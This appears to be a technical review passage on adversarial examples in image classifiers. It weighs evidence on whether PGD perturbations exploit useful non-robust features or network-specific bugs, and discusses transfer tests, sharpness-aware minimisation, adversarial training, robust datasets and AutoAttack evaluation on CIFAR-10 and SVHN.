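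The later decline in the table means that PGD finds fewer bugs, not that fewer exist. Any perturbation within 3/255 is also within 8/255, so at least 36% of the images still have a bug within the larger budget. PGD keeps lowering the loss for all 100 steps, even after the label changes, and with more room it can lower the loss further by adding features of the target class. An attack that stopped as soon as it fooled the network would probably return more bugs. Nakkiran searched for bugs on purpose and found non-transferring perturbations for 98.6% of images at 8/255.

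A single image can be vulnerable in many directions. Paiton and colleagues looked for the nearest decision boundary around each test image, then for the nearest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and in a standard network even the 50th perturbation was hard to see. An attack returns only one of the many adversarial examples near an image, so "bug" and "feature" describe that example, not the image or the network.

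Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD seem to conflict with the 0.2%, because only 52.1% of his examples at 8/255 made a new network predict the target class. The two experiments used different networks and numbers of attack steps, and they also measured different things. An example can move an ensemble well past the 0.10 threshold without making any one network choose the target. Many of the examples that failed Nakkiran's transfer test probably had scores in the middle of the range, where neither label fits well.

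### When transfer misleads

The score depends on the assumption that networks trained from other random starts will respond to a perturbation if it changes a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues support this with earlier findings that retrained networks, especially convolutional ones, converge to very similar decision boundaries. They expect the assumption to fail for some designs and datasets, particularly where performance varies a lot between training runs.

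It could also fail when performance doesn't vary. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) analyses data in which each class has two features and most images contain both. Either feature is enough to classify those images, so once a network has learned one, training does little to make it learn the other. Which feature it learns depends on its random initialization, with a probability of 0.5 for each.

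Suppose an attacker changes a feature that the attacked network learned, and that any other network has a 50% chance of learning. The chance that none of four other networks learned it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and in those cases the score would wrongly indicate a bug. With ten networks, as in Nakkiran's ensemble, the chance falls to 0.1%. If only one network in ten learns the feature, four other networks will all miss it 66% of the time, and ten will all miss it 35% of the time. A low score is therefore good evidence that the attacker didn't change a feature most networks learn, but weak evidence that the attacker didn't change one that few learn.

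A whole family of models can also be unable to use a feature. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model on images of handwritten digits, to which they had added a pattern that gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels predicts the digit perfectly, but a linear model can't multiply its inputs, so only the quadratic model used it. They could then fool either model without fooling the other. Without the added pattern, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two. A quadratic model retrained with a new seed would presumably also use the product, so the Jensen–Shannon score would identify this feature, which a test of transfer to a linear model would miss.

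Real networks differ less drastically, but whether an example passes a transfer test can still depend on which networks are used and how the attacker made the example. Mamede and colleagues independently varied the design, pretraining and training data of their detectors. Under AutoAttack, sharing the exact design raised transfer by 22.34 percentage points. Under the attack built for stability, shared pretraining and shared training data raised it most, by 21.25 and 19.03 points. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between some closely related designs, such as a small and a large vision transformer, but warns against relying on similarity of design to predict transfer.

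The opposite mistake is to attribute to the data a flaw that all the networks share. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives an intuitive argument against bugs: programs written separately and hastily are unlikely to contain the same error, yet adversarial examples often fool separately trained networks in the same way. A reader objected that people solving the same programming puzzle often do write the same bug. The objection is stronger for the four networks used for the Jensen–Shannon score, because they share a design, a training procedure and every training image.

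Two such shared flaws, described earlier, would both get high scores. Networks that memorise the same wrong labels should be vulnerable near the same mislabelled images, and Stevinson and colleagues showed that attacks that work by interference can transfer between networks that pack their features in the same arrangement. A simple remedy for the first problem is to train the comparison networks on a separate sample of images. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial examples transfer between networks with independently sampled training sets, so accidents of a single sample can't explain all transfer. Separate samples would still have the same correlations, so they would not remove shared interference.

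Even changing the architecture doesn't remove flaws that come from the training method. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarial training can make networks with different architectures sensitive to the same regions of an image, and that plain PGD examples then transfer among them. Those regions may well contain useful features, but the transfer alone doesn't show that they do.

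### Learning from mistakes alone

The relabelled-dataset test measures learnability, which is whether what a new network learns from a perturbation also works on ordinary images. Learnability is closer than transfer to what "useful feature" means. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the test proves less than it seems to, because a network can learn from another network's mistakes without any perturbations.

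He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then labelled the training images with the model's predictions and discarded every image it had classified correctly. The remaining 18,768 images were unaltered, and all had wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

In a second version, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used it to label photographs of clothes, so a dress might be called an "8". A new network trained only on the mislabelled clothes classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. He concluded that both experiments, like the original one, are an indirect form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one from its outputs.

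Ilyas and colleagues accepted the description but disagreed with the implication. A network that tends to call green images frogs will also give that label to a horse in a field, and a new network can learn from the mistake that green indicates "frog". This kind of distillation passes on useful features, as they had claimed. They added that the labels on Nakkiran's altered images all match the predictions of the network he attacked, yet a new network learned nothing useful from them, so matching an old network's predictions is evidently not enough to pass on useful features.

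The experiments also differ in where their labels come from. Wallace's come from a trained network, so they carry information about what it has learned. Ilyas and colleagues assigned labels at random or by a fixed rule, so the useful information in their experiment must come from the perturbations.

However, the clothes weaken the reading that learning requires the altered image to contain the target's pattern in a form found in ordinary images. A dress labelled "8" contains no handwritten 8, yet the new network still learned to recognise digits from such images. Learning therefore requires only that the old and new networks respond to odd inputs in similar ways, and that those responses are tied to ones that work on real digits.

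Wallace's smallest experiment shows why the second network must be tested on new images. He gave 32 random points random labels, trained a network to fit them all, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network got 23 of the original 32 points right, which guessing would achieve about 1% of the time. Since the labels were random, there was no useful feature to learn, and the second network had recovered labels the first had memorized. On new points it would have done no better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues tested on unseen images, so this explanation doesn't apply to their result.

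### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies five tests to cases from the research so far. "Feature" means the perturbation passes the test, and "bug" means it fails. A question mark means the entry is an expectation, not a direct measurement, and a dash means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Perturbation | Transfers to reseeded networks | To other architectures | To other paradigms | New networks learn from it | Survives augmentation |
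|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, large budget | Feature | Feature | Mostly bug | Feature | Feature |
| Nakkiran's non-transferring attack | Bug | – | – | Bug | Bug |
| Attack steering a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 to different classes | – | Bug | – | Feature | – |
| Attack on the product of two pixels | Feature? | Bug | – | Feature, for a quadratic learner? | – |
| Interference in networks with the same arrangement | Feature | – | – | Depends on the learner? | – |
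| Exploiting wrong labels that all the networks memorised | Feature? | Feature? | – | Bug? | – |

The tests all agree only in the second row, and that attack was designed to fail the first test. For ordinary PGD, the answer depends on the paradigm, as Li and colleagues found. In the third row, the examples of Waseda and colleagues taught new networks useful features, but classifying them by whether they transfer to another architecture would have labelled them bugs.

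Making the comparison network less like the original reduces the risk of mistaking a shared flaw for a feature, but increases the risk of missing a real feature that the new network doesn't use. Reseeding changes the network least, and changing the training paradigm changes it most. No choice of network avoids both errors, because whether a pattern counts as a feature depends partly on the learner.

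Learnability is the best of the five tests for wrong labels, since it directly checks whether the learned pattern works on new images. Its main drawback is that it judges only whole datasets, because a network can't learn to recognise frogs from one altered image of a dog. Transfer and stability under augmentation do apply to single examples. Stability needs only the attacked network and takes much less compute, and Crawford and colleagues mention it as an alternative to their score. They point out that it works only if the network was trained with augmentations, and that the result depends on how strong those were.

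Checking whether a perturbation takes the image outside the range of natural data doesn't separate the two kinds either. Nakkiran supposed that bugs do this, but Stevinson and colleagues expect the same of attacks that exploit interference, because these activate features in combinations that natural images never produce. Such attacks still change real features, and they can transfer almost perfectly.

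### Mostly features, or a spectrum?

The evidence suggests that some ordinary adversarial perturbations contain useful features, but it does not establish that bugs appear only when someone adds a special term to the attack. New networks learn from ordinary perturbations, which is hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless. Kernel calculations also find useful non-robust features without the weights of any particular network. Transfer is also consistent with perturbations containing features, but it is weak support because separately trained networks may share a flaw.

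The argument is a sound case for the existence of useful non-robust features, but it wrongly assumes that ordinary attacks don't produce bugs. Plain PGD has no special term, yet at 1/255, 64.3% of its successes on CIFAR-10 were bugs by the 0.10 threshold. The claim that attacks find features by default is true of CIFAR-10 attacks at 8/255, the budget most researchers study. A researcher explaining typical PGD examples at that budget can mostly ignore bugs, but ridding a network of all adversarial examples means removing bugs too, because an attacker can search for whichever kind remains.

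Crawford and colleagues suggest that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and their counts support this. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the share of bugs rises from 23.1% to 64.3% when the threshold goes from 0.01 to 0.10, so a large group of examples sits just above the strictest cut-off. We should also expect mixtures because a perturbation changes thousands of values at once, and some of the changes can add a feature of the target class while others exploit a quirk of one network.

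If the two kinds are ends of a spectrum, the score should predict how much a new network can learn. So far, the evidence linking the score to learning compares ordinary PGD with Nakkiran's attack, which are close to opposite ends of the scale. Researchers could test the range between them by attacking the CIFAR-10 training images with ordinary PGD at 3/255 and random targets, grouping the results by score, and training a separate network on each group. If the training images behave like the test images, about 18,000 of the 50,000 would score below 0.10, nearly as many as Wallace needed to reach 49.7%. A steady rise in accuracy from one group to the next would support a spectrum, while a sudden jump would suggest two distinct kinds. If the network trained on the lowest-scoring group learned as much as the others, the score would not be measuring useful features.

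## Which kind of adversarial example each defence removes

If bugs and feature-based examples have different causes, some change to training should remove one kind and leave the other. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method meant to improve ordinary accuracy. Bugs became much rarer, but the features of the data remained as easy to change as before.

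### Training for flat minima

Standard training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even when the weights shift slightly. It minimises

E[ max over ν with ‖ν‖ ≤ ρ of L(f_(θ+ν), x, y) ]

where ν is a change to the weights θ, and ρ is the greatest length that change may have. This is the formula for adversarial training with the worst-case change moved from the image to the weights. In practice, each training step moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.01 that rises to 0.50 within ρ, and another has a loss of 0.02 that rises only to 0.05. Standard training favours the first set and SAM the second.

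Tolerance to weight changes should also give some tolerance to input changes. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, an input change δ shifts the output by Wδ. Adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights shifts the output for that input by the same amount. Crawford and colleagues also had a more specific reason to try SAM, because their plots had shown a bug at the bottom of a sharp pit in the loss.

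On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the share of successful attacks that were bugs (a Jensen–Shannon score below 0.10) fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. The table converts the shares to percentages of all test images, assuming the SAM network's ordinary accuracy is 95%.

| Network and budget | Fooled by a bug | Fooled by another example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1/255 | 18% | 10% |
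| SAM, 1/255 | 4% | 11% |
| Standard, 3/255 | 36% | 55% |
| SAM, 3/255 | 14% | 73% |

At 1/255, the drop in bugs accounts for the whole gain in robust accuracy. At 3/255, bugs also became rarer, but robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, because PGD found feature-based examples for most of the same images. The results are even clearer on SVHN with a ResNet18, where at 3/255 the share of adversarial examples that were bugs fell from 34.7% to 0.2% and robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 64.0%. If both SVHN networks classify about 95% of unaltered images correctly, feature-based examples fooled them on about 31% of images both with and without the defence.

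To measure the features themselves, Crawford and colleagues used an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the attacked network. They tested each perturbation on that network but took the gradients from the four retrained networks, because those gradients should mostly follow shared features. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.38 for both the standard and the SAM network, and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. On SVHN, the average was 0.65 for the standard network, 0.59 for the SAM network and 1.03 for the adversarially trained one.

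One weakness is that the comparison networks were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes separately trained networks more alike, more perturbations will transfer between them and fewer will count as bugs, even if the attacked network is no more robust. Greater similarity between networks can't be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy was higher at 1/255, but it could account for much of the change at 3/255. Running Nakkiran's attack on a SAM network at several budgets would show whether SAM removes bugs or only makes PGD less likely to find them.

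### The claim that SAM teaches robust features

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, that SAM improves robustness, but they explained it differently. They argued that SAM, like adversarial training, makes a network rely more on robust features.

Their theory uses data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and n non-robust features. Each non-robust feature is a noisy number with variance 1 and a mean of η in one class and −η in the other. A linear classifier adds up the features, and W is its weight on the robust feature divided by its total weight on the others. Standard training gives

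W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with a budget ε smaller than η multiplies W by η/(η − ε), so a budget of half η doubles W. For SAM, Zhang and colleagues derive a multiplier of about 1 + 2ε²/3, where ε here limits the change to the weights.

The SAM multiplier depends on an error in the proof, which replaces exp(−w²/2n) with exp(−w²). With the correct term, the multiplier is about 1 + ε²/(3n). For 100 non-robust features and an ε of 0.1, W grows by 0.003%, far too little to explain a measurable gain. Every feature in the model also predicts the label, so the model has no bugs and could not have shown SAM removing them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't directly apply to networks with many layers.

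Their experiments are stronger. With an L2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.125), SAM raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.7% to 51.8% and hardly changed its ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 11.4% to 25.4%. The paper's headline comparison starts from 3.4%, but that network was trained with Adam, which gave less robust networks than plain gradient descent. SAM also made it harder to fool a text classifier by swapping words.

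These results fit Crawford and colleagues' explanation at least as well. A budget of 0.125 is a third of the average length needed to change a feature in their CIFAR-10 networks, so most of the examples that SAM prevented were probably bugs. If SAM made features more robust, the benefit should extend to larger budgets, but at 5/255 the SAM network's robust accuracy was 0.7%, the same as the standard network's.

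Accuracy on unperturbed images supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with a budget of only 1/255 lowered it from 76.5% to 72.1%, as expected if the network lost useful non-robust features. SAM raised it to 78.7%. This evidence is not conclusive on its own, because SAM could lose some useful features and make up for them by generalising better in other ways.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond ordinary ResNets. Zhang and colleagues compared designs on CIFAR-10 and found that SAM raised robust accuracy by 11.9 points for the ResNet-18, but by only 2.4 for a wider ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. Crawford and colleagues sorted examples only for ordinary ResNets, so the two smaller gains could come from removing either kind of adversarial example.

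### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training uses whatever perturbations PGD finds, so it should affect both kinds. Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet50 against attacks of 8/255 and then attacked it at several budgets. The last two columns of the table are again estimated shares of all test images, based on the network's ordinary accuracy of 87.8%.

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successes | Fooled by a bug | Fooled by another example |
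|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% | 4% | 5% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% | 10% | 17% |
| 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% | 18% | 56% |
| 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 3% | 83% |

At 8/255, bugs make up 36.6% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network and only 0.2% of those on the standard network. The standard network's share is so low because PGD nearly always changes its features instead at this budget, so the difference doesn't show that adversarial training creates bugs. It is fairer to compare the networks at budgets where they are about equally vulnerable. The standard network's robust accuracy is 66.5% at 1/255, close to the adversarially trained network's 61.6% at 8/255. At those budgets, bugs make up 64.3% of successful attacks on the standard network and 36.6% of those on the adversarially trained one.

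Adversarial training makes both kinds harder to find, and it seems to affect bugs more. On SVHN, bugs were only 9.4% of successes at 8/255 and 7.0% at 16/255. Some of this may again come from the score, because Springer and colleagues found that robust features are more alike across networks, which would make attacks on them transfer more and look less like bugs. Adversarial training also changes how a network packs its features, so part of its benefit could come from reducing harmful interference.

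The protection against changed features ends soon after perturbations exceed the training budget. Changing a feature takes an average perturbation of 0.051 (13/255) per value, and most images are vulnerable at 16/255. By 32/255 a perturbation can be plainly visible, so some successful attacks at that size may no longer be adversarial examples in the strict sense.

### Robust datasets

SAM and adversarial training both change how a network learns, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tried changing only the images. To make each image in their robust dataset, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it to make the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network respond as it does to a particular training image. They then gave the altered photograph that training image's label. Patterns that this network does not use should stay as they were in the photograph, and so have no connection with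 the label.

A ResNet-50 trained on these images in the standard way classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 48.2% with an L2 budget of 0.25 and 21.9% with a budget of 0.5. At the same two budgets, a network trained in the standard way on the original images scored 4.5% and 0%, and an adversarially trained network scored 82.5% and 70.9%.

Engstrom and colleagues called the robust dataset a counterexample to any claim that a part of standard training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. Standard training on this dataset had produced a much more robust network than standard training on the original images. The argument holds only if the network really is robust, and testing with PGD can overestimate robustness.

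### When PGD overestimates robustness

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. One is PGD's fixed step size, which can leave it stuck at a poor perturbation. The other is cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for an image of class y is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over the other classes

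Here zᵢ is the network's score for class i, and pᵢ is the probability computed from the scores. When the network is very confident in y, p_y is almost 1 and every other pᵢ is almost 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. If two classes score 200 and 0, the second has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD then has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it raises that probability to 12% and restores the gradient.

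Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far
- the same attack with a loss based on ratios of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are rescaled
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class
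- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 published defences. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tested networks trained on a robust dataset with AutoAttack. A small convolutional network had 52.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 but 0.0% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 52.2%, while each of its other three attacks brought it below 0.1%. Three other network designs also ended up below 1%. Networks trained on images that Tsilivis and colleagues had optimised for robustness with a different method, which they developed themselves, failed in the same way.

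They attribute the false robustness to overconfidence. As training went on, the gradients shrank towards zero around correctly classified images and grew around misclassified ones. But their procedure encouraged this, because they trained for up to 2,000 epochs without augmentation and kept the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under PGD. Selecting the learning rate this way favours networks whose gradients have vanished.

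Li and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with and without augmentation. Under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 8.2% without augmentation and 20.8% with mirror images, crops and colour changes, which is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. At 4/255 in the L-infinity norm, accuracy was 14.4% under PGD and 12.4% under AutoAttack, so vanishing gradients were not a large problem there. Ilyas and colleagues also tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a loss that compares scores directly, and neither lowered their result by more than 2 points. Robust datasets therefore give a network some real robustness, but only against small perturbations.

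Self-supervised encoders trained on a robust dataset had almost no robustness. At a perturbation size of 4/255, robust accuracy was 0.2% for a contrastive encoder and 2.7% for a masked-modelling one. Li and colleagues concluded that the data are not the only source of vulnerability and that defences must also deal with weaknesses in the model.

### Features that return

A network trained on robust data could still be vulnerable because standard training leaves it with bugs. Crawford and colleagues tested this by sorting the successful attacks on a ResNet50 trained on a robust version of CIFAR-10. The last two columns show estimated shares of all test images, based on the network's ordinary accuracy of 84.5%.

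| Budget | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, robust dataset | Fooled by a bug | Fooled by another example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 83.2% | 42.2% | 17% | 25% |
| 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.3% | 23% | 52% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% | 2.0% | 8% | 75% |

At a budget of 8/255, PGD found adversarial examples that were not bugs for 75% of the images. Even with every bug removed, robust accuracy would be at most about 10%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. At 3/255, the smallest budget, the same calculation gives at most 59%, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training, so bugs could account for up to 17 points of the 41-point gap. Crawford and colleagues' conclusion that the gap does not come from bugs is right for 8/255 but too strong for 3/255.

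They attribute the gap to non-robust features that re-emerge during training. To check, they built a second-order dataset the same way as the robust dataset, but with the network trained on the robust images in place of the adversarially trained one. If that network had kept the robust features, the new images should have looked like the classes on their labels. Instead they looked like the unrelated photographs they started from, as images made with a standard network do.

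This shows that small changes are enough to produce the required activations in the network's last hidden layer, so the network is not robust in the way its source was. Looking at the images can't show whether the features it learned are useful. The high scores can't show this either, because the comparison networks learned from the same robust dataset and could share sensitivities to artefacts of the one network that generated it. Training a new network on the second-order dataset and testing it on ordinary photographs would check directly whether the features are useful.

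Re-emergence is still plausible, because robust features can combine into a brittle one, as in the cluster data Frei and colleagues studied. Crawford and colleagues give a similar explanation, that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset.

That explanation is consistent with Li and colleagues' view that the data are not the only source of vulnerability, although it attributes most of the remaining weakness at larger perturbation budgets to features rather than bugs. The data still matter, since changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at 3/255 from 3.7% to 42.2%. But these results rule out the stronger hope that standard training on suitably filtered images could replace adversarial training. A robust dataset is fixed before training begins, so it cannot penalise brittle combinations that the network forms later. Adversarial training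 can penalise them as they appear because it attacks the network throughout training.
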